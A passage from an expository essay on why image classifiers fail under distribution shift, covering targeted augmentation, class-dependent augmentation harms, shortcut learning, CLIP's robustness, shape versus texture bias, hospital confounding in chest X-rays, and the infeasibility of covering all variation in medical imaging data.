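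Newer image generators can do more than add noise. For example, they can turn a clear street into a snowy one. Resemblance probably matters here too, so generated snow should help with real snow if a network responds to both in much the same way. But someone still has to anticipate snow and ask for it. The generator must also preserve whatever the label depends on, which Zhou and colleagues' generator may have failed to do for wildlife.

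### Randomising only what misleads

Although nobody can collect images from every hospital, people often know how hospitals differ. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, turned this knowledge into a rule for choosing augmentations. They divide the features of an image into four kinds, which are easiest to see with automatic cameras that photograph wildlife:

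| Feature | Differs between cameras? | Predicts the species at new cameras? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | The animal itself |
| Noise | No | No | Which way the animal faces |
| Robust domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| Spurious domain-dependent | Yes | No | Whether the view has two trees or three |

Generic augmentations such as flips randomise only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentations randomise everything that differs between cameras, including the habitat, which helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. Targeted augmentations randomise the spurious features but preserve the habitat.

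The theory behind the rule covers linear regression with unlimited images from each of D training domains. Suppose that there are p domain-dependent features, of which p_r are robust. The excess risk is the difference between a model's average risk over all domains, including new ones, and the lowest risk that any linear model can reach. Let C be the excess risk of a model that ignores all domain-dependent features. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk is

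- at least C(1 − D/p) with generic augmentation or none, if D is smaller than p;
- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, for any number of domains;
- at most C[1/D + 2(p_r + 2) ln(4Dp_r) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] with targeted augmentation.

Here γ² measures how much the domains differ compared with the variation inside each one, and must exceed 1. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and must satisfy D > 2(p_r + 2) ln(4Dp_r)/(1 − r)². Gao and colleagues used five robust features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10 in their simulations. For those values, with 250 domains and r = 0.3, the bounds imply an excess risk of at most 0.034C for targeted augmentation and at least 0.50C for generic augmentation or none. The excess risk for domain-invariant augmentation is C.

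Unlimited images from each domain do not help the untargeted models, because the problem is having too few domains. With only three hospitals, the colour of the tissue stain will correlate with the severity of the disease by chance, and more slides from the same hospitals will repeat the correlation. Randomising the stain colour removes the correlation.

Gao and colleagues tried the idea on three real datasets and compared it with the best of several generic and domain-invariant methods:

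- For slides of lymph nodes, they randomly varied the stain colour. Accuracy at a new hospital rose from 75.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 15.2 points.
- For wildlife cameras, they cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. The score at new cameras rose by 3.2 points, from 33.3% to 36.5%. (The score is macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and counts every species equally.)
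- The third dataset consists of sound recordings of birds, which the networks processed as images of frequency over time. Pasting calls onto other recordings from the same region and varying the colours of these images raised macro F1 from 31.8% to 37.8%.

Pasting animals onto backgrounds from all cameras, without preserving their habitat, lowered the score from 36.5% to 34.7%. Ignoring the region lowered the birdcall score from 37.8% to 33.7%.

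The largest gain came on the hospital slides, which the theorem does not cover. It requires at least 29 training domains even with a single robust feature, and the slides came from three hospitals. On the wildlife images, the network's score at new cameras remained well below the 50.2% it reached at familiar ones. The benefit was also smaller for CLIP, which starts from web-scale pretraining. Targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on slides from new hospitals from 96.0% to 97.1%, and its wildlife score from 43.5% to 45.5%.

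This method requires the designer to know which differences between domains are misleading and which are informative, and to be able to change the misleading ones without altering the informative ones. For the slides, the designer had to know that the shape of the cells is evidence of cancer and stain colour is not. For the cameras, the designer needed outlines of the animals and a record of which species each camera had photographed. A targeted augmentation can therefore prepare a network for a new hospital if the hospital differs in a way that somebody has foreseen. Varying the stain colour would not prepare it for a scanner that distorts the shape of cells.

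### When the transformation changes the answer

A wrong augmentation can also do harm, as with the upside-down 6 that keeps its label. Suppose a network has to tell from a radiograph whether the left or the right lung has collapsed, and both are equally common. If the program mirrors half of the images but leaves the labels alone, half of the images that show a collapsed left lung now have the label "right". Unless lettering or another clue shows that an image has been mirrored, no classifier can then do better than chance on the augmented data. Swapping the label whenever the program mirrors an image fixes this and teaches the network equivariance instead of invariance.

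Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, put the general point into a short theorem. Let f* be the function that gives the correct answer for every image. If some transformed copy gx has a correct answer f*(gx) that differs from its label y, and the network fits all the augmented data perfectly, then

f(gx) = y ≠ f*(gx)

and the network is wrong on that copy. How much this matters in use depends on whether real images look like the mislabelled copies. In the case of the 6 they do, so the harm there is direct.

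The same transformation can be safe for one class and harmful for another. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random crops and lowered the minimum share of the photograph a crop could keep from 100% to 8% in steps, training 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy improved, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. A loss of 22 points in one of 1,000 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.022 points, so a developer who tunes the crops for average accuracy will not notice the loss.

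It is less clear how many classes lose accuracy. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. They rejected it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence and 2.6% at 99%. If cropping had no effect on any class, chance would produce about 5% and 1%, so the 99% result is more convincing. In two newer architectures, they rejected the hypothesis at 99% confidence for at most 0.7% of classes. Augmentation is also not the only cause, since weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is unrelated to image content, had a similar effect. For ResNet-50 with weight decay, the 99% test identified 15.3% of classes.

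Accuracy losses caused by augmentation can carry over when a network is reused for a new task. In one experiment, researchers kept the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer to recognise wildlife species. Accuracy on one species was 70% when the original training did not use random crops and 30% when it did. A hospital that builds on a downloaded network may therefore inherit a weakness from augmentations it didn't choose.

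Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, likewise reported accuracy losses of as much as 20% for individual ImageNet classes, and little progress in preventing them. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) described a method that limits how much augmentation widens the accuracy gap between classes. Using such a method, or even checking for the problem, requires accuracy figures for each class.

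### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Augmentation can remove a shortcut the developer knows about, as with the scanner mark that predicted illness, but real images usually contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying shortcuts under controlled conditions. The network has to recognise a car's body type, but in training two shortcuts, the background and a second object in the picture, also predict the answer. The training set has 8,000 images, with equal numbers of each body type, so only the shortcuts are out of balance. The researchers also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, a watermark that they say affects nearly every modern vision model. Large models struggled with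 several shortcuts at once, and so did methods designed to combat shortcuts.

The earlier hospital example shows how this can happen. The anatomy indicates the correct label for 90% of images everywhere, and the scanner mark does so for 95% of the training images. Suppose a second shortcut, the way the technician framed the chest, indicates the correct label for 93% of the training images. If the three cues are right or wrong independently of each other given the label, the best classifier takes a majority vote. The framing then changes the answer only when the anatomy and the mark disagree, which happens on 14% of the training images.

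Then the developer randomises the mark in every copy. The best classifier can now use only the anatomy and the framing. The framing is right more often, so the classifier follows it whenever the two disagree, and the framing determines every answer. At a new hospital where neither the mark nor the framing is related to illness, the majority vote would have been right for 70% of patients, while the classifier trained on the randomised copies is right for 50%.

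Li and colleagues report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces several shortcuts without strengthening the rest. In the hospital example, a developer who also noticed the framing could randomise it and reach 90% at both hospitals.

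## Does a much larger dataset close the gap?

Targeted augmentation works only on differences that somebody has noticed. A very large collection of photographs from many sources might also contain unnoticed ones, so a network trained on it might not need a list of disturbances.

### From one million photographs to 400 million

In 2019 there was little evidence that a much larger dataset would close the gap. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and the same kind of paid annotators. Networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set. The best networks lost slightly less than the others, which suggests that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test set over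 the years, since the best networks would then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder and that the networks could not handle even this small change.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too, so they first fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the unusual set from accuracy on the ordinary one. Whatever a network achieves beyond the prediction is its effective robustness:

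ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

If networks that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on ImageNetV2, a network that scores 76% on the first and 67% on the second has an effective robustness of 3 points. Most methods designed to make networks robust provided almost no effective robustness to natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but closed less than half of the gap.

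A year later, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, about 300 times as many images as in ImageNet's training set. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest, so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had been trained on ImageNet and had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

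| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
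| ImageNet-A | Photographs that misled a ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 77.1% |

These gains are very large, but the last row exaggerates them because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 had misclassified. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch are fairer tests, since they use all of ImageNet's classes and nobody chose their images to make a ResNet fail. CLIP cut the drop from 11.9 points to 6.1 on ImageNetV2 and from 51 points to 16 on ImageNet-Sketch.

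Radford and colleagues also fitted a classifier to CLIP's features with the more than one million labels in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly. The added labels, all from ImageNet's distribution, improved accuracy on only one other set, ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

### Where the robustness came from

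CLIP differed from earlier networks in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions, its loss function and its text prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on the pairs. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet, so captions and the loss function could not explain CLIP's robustness. They also trained networks without captions on photographs from YFCC, a broader Flickr collection. These networks were about as robust as CLIP models trained on the same collection with captions.

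They concluded that the more varied training distribution caused most of the gain, while the other four factors, including the number of images, contributed little or nothing. A developer who plans to collect data would therefore probably gain little from ten million more frames of the same roads, but might gain a lot from frames of different places.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Sketches and cartoons are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. Perhaps CLIP did well on ImageNet-Sketch simply because it had trained on thousands of sketches, some nearly identical to those in the test.

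Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the suspicion that CLIP does well because its training data contains close matches to the test images, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They worked with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. Its accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain most of its success. They also found a subset of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION, that was enough to match the original performance on these tests.

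A second study by the group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed an entire visual style from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted LAION images by style and kept two pure collections, one with about 57 million natural photographs and another with about 16 million renditions such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained only on the photographs did much worse on test sets of drawings than a model trained on a mixed sample. The researchers concluded that web-scale training gives only an "illusion" of generalising to new domains.

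The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a violin without having seen a nearly identical sketch, if it has seen many other sketches. When its training data contains no sketches at all, it loses much of this ability. The theory of support roughly predicts this, though it would also have allowed a total loss, which didn't happen.

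In a hospital, the missing style might be the output of a new scanner. The web contains very few such images, and accuracy depends heavily on how many there are. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept appears in training data with how well models recognise it, for 34 models and five training collections. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor. If a tenfold increase added 10 percentage points, going from 60% to 90% would take a thousand times as many examples. Collecting that many more images is feasible for dogs but not for a rare scanner fault.

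### Distortions made to be new

If web data already contains blurred and heavily compressed pictures, the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on that data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement, *LAION-C*, with six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. Each distortion is applied at increasing strengths, and people took the same test in a laboratory.

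The distortions were hard for people and for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people had done far better than networks on distortions that the networks had not trained on. Scale therefore seems to have given models more than familiarity with particular corruptions, which challenges the claim that large models merely memorise the web.

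This result is weaker evidence for a safety case because the six distortions, like the 15 in ImageNet-C, are a small sample of the possible ones. A model that outperforms people on pictures covered with stickers may still have a high error rate in a snowstorm.

### Objects without their texture

In September 2026, Kato, He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and some became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others showed many small copies of an object side by side, which preserved its inner details but destroyed its overall shape. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

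In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". Networks trained on images with text were more like people overall, but lost this advantage when the test isolated or disrupted the overall shape. He said that current models don't fully resemble human vision despite training on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people (quoted in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer*, 2026).

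*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, compared people and neural networks on images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. When the images had no shading to reveal depth, five leading networks identified the object by its shape in 35% of trials on average, compared with 87% for people. The tasks were not quite the same, because only the people were told which cue to use. But even if naming either the shape or the texture counts as correct, the networks reach only 61%.

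A network can be safe without using the same visual cues as people. Texture may work well for analyzing tissue slides. But outlines matter when texture and other cues disappear, as in fog or at dusk, because a network that depends on texture then lacks the information it needs.

Other recent results are more favorable to scale. In January 2026 *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reported that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy in its experiments. CoCa dates from 2022, so newer vision-language models may well do better. Temple University (2025) reported on an experiment in which children aged three to five identified objects in pictures that appeared for as little as a tenth of a second. The children beat the best vision models, except for those with more visual experience than any human could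 have. More data did close that gap, but it took a very large number of images.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, argues instead that purely convolutional networks will remain biased towards texture whatever the data or augmentation, because the bias comes from their architecture. He may be right about those networks, but his claim does not cover every network that learns from images. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes networks trained on sequences of views of the same scene, together with information about how the camera moved. Without training on the test's own task, they matched the accuracy of 350 people on a test of three-dimensional shape, where standard vision models had fallen well short. Like Fang and colleagues' experiments, this result suggests that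 the content of the data matters more than the amount.

### Three million animals

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that large and varied test sets mislead people about how a model will perform elsewhere. Their clearest example is a 2020 network trained on over three million wildlife camera images from 18 American studies. It was about 97% accurate on images from those studies, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region.

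The dataset was already large for ecology and covered multiple sites. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray attribute the gap to the number of possible combinations of distance, angle, background and other species. Any finite dataset leaves out most of these combinations, and the test set leaves out the same ones as the training set because both come from the same cameras.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further and call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside highly constrained tasks. This seems too strong. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the old test set overstated accuracy on the new one by more than ten points, but a developer could still use it to tell which networks were better. A benchmark can be useful for ranking models even if it can't predict the error rate in a particular forest. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray are surely right that benchmarks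 can't predict that rate. They recommend letting users run a model on their own labelled images before adopting it, which they say is the only true evaluation for any specific use.

### When a second hospital makes the model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a hospital's own images to the training set helps, using four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. They trained a network on one collection and tested it on that collection and a second one. Then they added training images from the second collection and repeated the test. Four starting collections, three possible additions and nine labels (such as pneumonia or no finding) gave 108 cases.

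The researchers divided each test set into four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases (43%), even though the test set included patients from that hospital. When they held the total number of training images fixed, so that the second hospital added variety but not volume, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

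These percentages count every drop, however small. If the second hospital made no difference, random variation between training runs would produce drops in about half of the cases. The 43% therefore shows that adding the hospital did not reliably help, but it is weak evidence of how much harm it did. The pattern of the drops, which depends on how common each disease is at each hospital, is stronger evidence.

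| Label | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% | 1.31% | 4.84% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 17.05% | 12.38% | 2.51% | 9.15% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 11.83% | 26.01% | 2.11% | 1.23% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.19% | 9.25% | 4.66% | 0.31% |
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |

A patient from MIMIC is about five times as likely to be labeled with pneumonia as a patient from NIH, so knowing the hospital helps to predict the disease. Combining data from the two hospitals therefore creates the same kind of shortcut as the metal tokens in Zech and colleagues' data.

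Bayes' rule shows what this does to an individual patient. Let L be the number of times likelier the visible signs in the lungs are in a patient with pneumonia than in one without. Then

odds of pneumonia = L × (odds of pneumonia at that hospital)

Suppose L is 20. For a MIMIC patient, the odds of pneumonia are 20 × 0.0682/0.9318 ≈ 1.46, a probability of 59%. For an NIH patient with exactly the same signs, the probability is 21%. If the network reports pneumonia above 50%, it flags the first patient and misses the second. A network trained on MIMIC alone would have learned only MIMIC's rate and would probably have flagged both, so adding the NIH images caused the network to miss NIH patients who are ill.

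Using each hospital's base rate reduces the network's mistakes on average, and doctors use base rates too. If the NIH figures are right, four out of five NIH patients with these signs don't have pneumonia. But the remaining mistakes fall on the sick patients of one hospital, and the rule fails when the rate changes, for instance during an outbreak. Zech and colleagues had found that training on two hospitals improved average performance on a joint test set, but performance in the worst group could still have fallen.

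### Traces of the hospital in 64 pixels

This account requires that networks can recognise the hospital, and Compton and colleagues found that they can. They took networks trained only to detect disease and fitted a simple linear classifier to the last hidden layer. The classifier told the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals the network had never trained on. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on the disease.

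They also trained networks to identify the hospital from a small square at the centre of each X-ray. A square of 8 × 8 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, was enough to separate MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. It was also enough to identify which of the four hospitals an X-ray came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Cropping out the metal token in the corner would therefore not hide the hospital. Augmentation did not hide it either, because the random flips, small rotations and crops used to train the networks in the main experiment all leave the image's texture intact.

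If networks use the hospital to diagnose disease, accuracy should improve for patients whose diagnosis the hospital predicts correctly (sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other) and fall for everyone else. Compton and colleagues saw both changes in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell. A network that had only become less likely to diagnose disease would instead improve on healthy patients at both hospitals and get worse on sick patients at both. In 44 of the 47 cases, the worst group was one whose diagnosis the hospital predicts incorrectly.

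Adding a second hospital's data did the most harm when the disease was much less common there than at the first hospital. The added data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is easy to see, even though the condition's rate differs about sevenfold between MIMIC and NIH. It often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder to see. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on which hospital an image came from when the disease is less visible. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% even for an enlarged heart, and 16% for pneumonia.

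### Why balancing did not always help

Compton and colleagues removed the correlation between hospital and disease by discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the rate was the same at both. For pneumonia at MIMIC and NIH, this means discarding most of NIH's images. NIH has about 1,480 images labeled with pneumonia, so to match MIMIC's rate of 6.82%, a developer can keep only about 21,700 of NIH's 113,000 images.

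Balancing gave a better result than the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but the balanced mixture was better than the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of those 45. Balancing also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had not done harm, probably because it discarded so much data. With the number of images held fixed, balanced two-hospital training lowered worst-group accuracy in 16% of all cases, compared with 27% when balancing also shrank the dataset.

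Lost data cannot explain the failures that remain. Compton and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result by Puli and colleagues that may explain them. Balancing makes disease and hospital independent across the whole dataset, but they can still depend on each other among images that look alike.

Suppose, as a toy example, that disease makes a patch of the X-ray one step brighter, and that the scanner at hospital B does the same. Half of the patients at each hospital are ill, so the data are balanced. The network's only input is the brightness of that patch.

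| Patient | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 |
| Ill, hospital A | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 1 |
| Ill, hospital B | 2 |

The network can classify brightness 0 and 2 correctly. At brightness 1 it has to give the same answer for hospital A's ill patients and hospital B's healthy patients, so it gets one of these groups entirely wrong. Its overall accuracy is 75% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. If it could identify the scanner with certainty, it could subtract the extra step and classify everyone correctly. Balancing is therefore least dependable when the image reveals the hospital imperfectly. The experiments loosely fit this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was hardest to identify from the networks trained on that label (93% against 99%).

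Compton and colleagues used one architecture from 2017 and chose when to stop training using a score that didn't account for the groups. They also didn't try weighting the images, which balances the hospitals without discarding any data. A developer might recover some of the lost accuracy by setting a separate threshold for each hospital. Better methods would probably change the counts, but training on the pooled data would still reward a model for using the hospital as a cue.

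### Choosing which source to add

A developer with a dozen hospitals on offer would like to know beforehand which ones will help. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, propose a test. They start from a simple observation about mixtures. Suppose the developer has n₁ examples at distance δ₁ from the distribution in use and adds n₂ examples at distance δ₂. For a broad family of distance measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance of the mixture is at most

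(n₁δ₁ + n₂δ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

With 1,000 examples at distance 0.1 and 9,000 at distance 0.5, this limit is 0.46. The dataset is ten times as large, which makes estimates more precise, but it may now describe the wrong population. Whether the model improves depends on which effect is stronger. (In Compton and colleagues' experiments the added images brought the training data closer to the test data, so distance alone would have predicted an improvement.)

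Shen and colleagues studied intensive care records, not images. They used 1,500 training records from each of 12 American hospitals to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours, whether the patient would die. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at one other hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at another by 0.01.

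Their test works like this:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from your own.
2. Apply it to the candidate's records and average the probability it gives to "candidate".
3. Prefer the candidates with the lowest average. Around 0.5 the two hospitals are hard to tell apart, and near 1 they are very different.

For hospital 199, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data alone. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race statistics did not reliably predict performance. The new score did, but its correlation with the change in AUC between hospitals was only −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. These results are for logistic regression. Shen and colleagues also tested a tree-based model and a neural network, and with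 the neural network, even data from the three most distant hospitals helped hospital 443 slightly.

The score did not predict accuracy in the worst subgroup of patients. With data from the three closest hospitals added, that accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples, which is plausible with 400 test records per hospital, but a hospital deciding whether to add data will often have samples that small.

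The score would have a further problem with chest X-rays. It relies on some hospitals being harder to tell apart than others, but Compton and colleagues' classifiers separated every pair almost perfectly, so every candidate would score close to 1. Another finding by Shen and colleagues may be more useful for images. When they trained a model on the candidate's data alone and tested it at the home hospital, the result gave some indication of whether adding that data would help (a correlation of 0.47). This test requires labelled images from the home hospital. To catch the failures that Compton and colleagues found, the developer would also have to check the model on sick and healthy patients separately at every hospital where it will be used.

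## How far can data collection cover the variation in medical imaging?

A model may fail on scans unlike those in its training data, so a developer could try to collect every kind of scan the model will be used on. Whether this is feasible depends on how many things vary between patients and hospitals, and how many of their combinations matter.

### What varies

Some of the variation comes from the patients. Anatomy changes with age, sex and build, and some people have implants or have had surgery. A disease looks different at different stages, or when the patient has a second disease. Patient populations also differ between hospitals, so one may see more advanced cases than another. Dorfner, Patel and colleagues (2025) report in *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* that children's brain tumours often look different from adults'. For example, glioblastomas in adults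 are often in the frontal or temporal lobes, while a comparably dangerous childhood tumour usually grows in the brainstem.

The rest of the variation comes from how the hospital makes the image. In MRI, the contrast between tissues depends on the scanner and on the protocol, the settings that technicians choose for the scan. *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI* (Meyer, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2021) used scans of 421 patients with multiple sclerosis from 29 scanner models by four manufacturers. One setting, the time between radio pulses, ranged from 4.9 to 5,000 milliseconds.

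In pathology, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections, stains them with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) and photographs them with a slide scanner. Each step differs between laboratories. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, call sensitivity to staining a major barrier to using pathology models. Artefacts, such as blur from a patient moving or a fold in the tissue, add further variation. The training data also cannot include images from scanners released after training has ended.

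### Why the data are hard to get

Many diseases are rare. Doctors in the United States diagnose about 5,500 children a year with brain tumours of all types. Dorfner and colleagues list several public MRI datasets, including one of 2,000 adults with diffuse glioma, a common kind of malignant brain tumour. The corresponding paediatric dataset has 228 patients, and one from Africa has 95 cases. Datasets are hard to pool because some contain one type of MRI image and others several, and because annotators marked the tumours in different ways.

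Privacy rules limit what hospitals can share, and expert labels are expensive. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that outlining cancer on 546 slides of prostate tissue took about three years. Trained undergraduates drew the outlines, senior reviewers supervised them, and a pathologist with over 30 years' experience made the final check. Even experts often disagree about how aggressive a prostate cancer looks, with agreement between 0.43 and 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

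Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Cardiac Image Segmentation*, named scarce labels and poor performance across domains as limits on models that outline the heart. *Atlas 2* (2026), a paper on a large pathology model, still calls it logistically and financially challenging to label enough data to represent the full range of disease, staining and scanners.

### Counting the combinations

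A simple scheme for describing scans might have seven factors:

| Factor | Number of levels |
|---|---|
| Scanner vendor | 5 |
| Clinical setting, such as emergency or outpatient | 4 |
| Protocol | 6 |
| Age band | 5 |
| Sex | 2 |
| Implant or other illness | 10 |
| Severity of artefacts | 4 |

Multiplying these gives 48,000 combinations. Thirty cases of each would make 1.44 million scans of patients with the disease. If 800 people a year develop it, collecting the scans would take 1,800 years.

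Even if a model misreads none of 30 test scans from one combination, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate there is below about 9.5%. If a sixth vendor entered the market, it would add 9,600 combinations, which would take another 360 years to cover.

The factors and the 800 cases are illustrative, and the count treats all combinations as equally important. If all combinations were equally common, ten years of cases would still leave about 85% of new patients in a combination with no training example. Real patients are concentrated in the common combinations, so the true share would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but the rare combinations would take even longer to collect.

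### Is it enough to cover each factor separately?

A dataset may not need all 48,000 combinations, because a network trained on every vendor and every age band might also work on new pairings of the two. If the effects of the seven factors simply add together, 30 well-chosen kinds of scan are enough to predict all 48,000, by the same reasoning as in the earlier example with ten scanners and ten patient sizes.

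Between these extremes, a developer could cover every pair of levels, or every group of three. The table shows the fewest scans that could provide 30 cases of each pair or group.

| What the dataset covers | Fewest kinds of scan | Fewest scans | Years at 800 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 10 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Every pair of levels | 60 | 1,800 | 2.25 |
| Every group of three levels | 300 | 9,000 | 11.25 |
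| Every full combination | 48,000 | 1,440,000 | 1,800 |

The reply therefore makes the task look far more manageable, but its minimums assume that the developer can find patients with any required combination of features on demand. Suppose that 1% of patients have a certain implant, 5% of scans have severe artefacts, and the two are independent. Both then occur together in one scan in 2,000, so collecting 30 examples would take 60,000 scans on average, or 75 years at 800 scans a year.

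How far data collection can cover the variation also depends on whether the factors interact, and some do. For example, how much a metal implant distorts an MRI scan depends on the magnet's strength and the protocol. Networks also do not reliably generalize to new combinations of factors they have seen separately. Perin and Deny's networks saw every digit and every angle in training, but did badly on the one pairing of digit and angle that was missing.

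Real collections can also cover each factor but leave out most combinations of factors. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides, has material from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that each TCGA site code stands for one institution's cases of one cancer type. A network that recognises the site can therefore infer the cancer type, much as the networks in the chest X-ray experiments could use the hospital to predict disease.

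### What happens at hospitals outside the dataset

External validation means testing a model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. In a 2022 review of 86 algorithms for radiological diagnosis, Yu, Mohajer and Eng found that 81% did worse on external data than on internal data. About a quarter of the algorithms lost at least 0.10 in performance on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the losses were smaller, so algorithms often work fairly well at new institutions. The review doesn't show how much of the decline came from differences in scanners, patients or labels.

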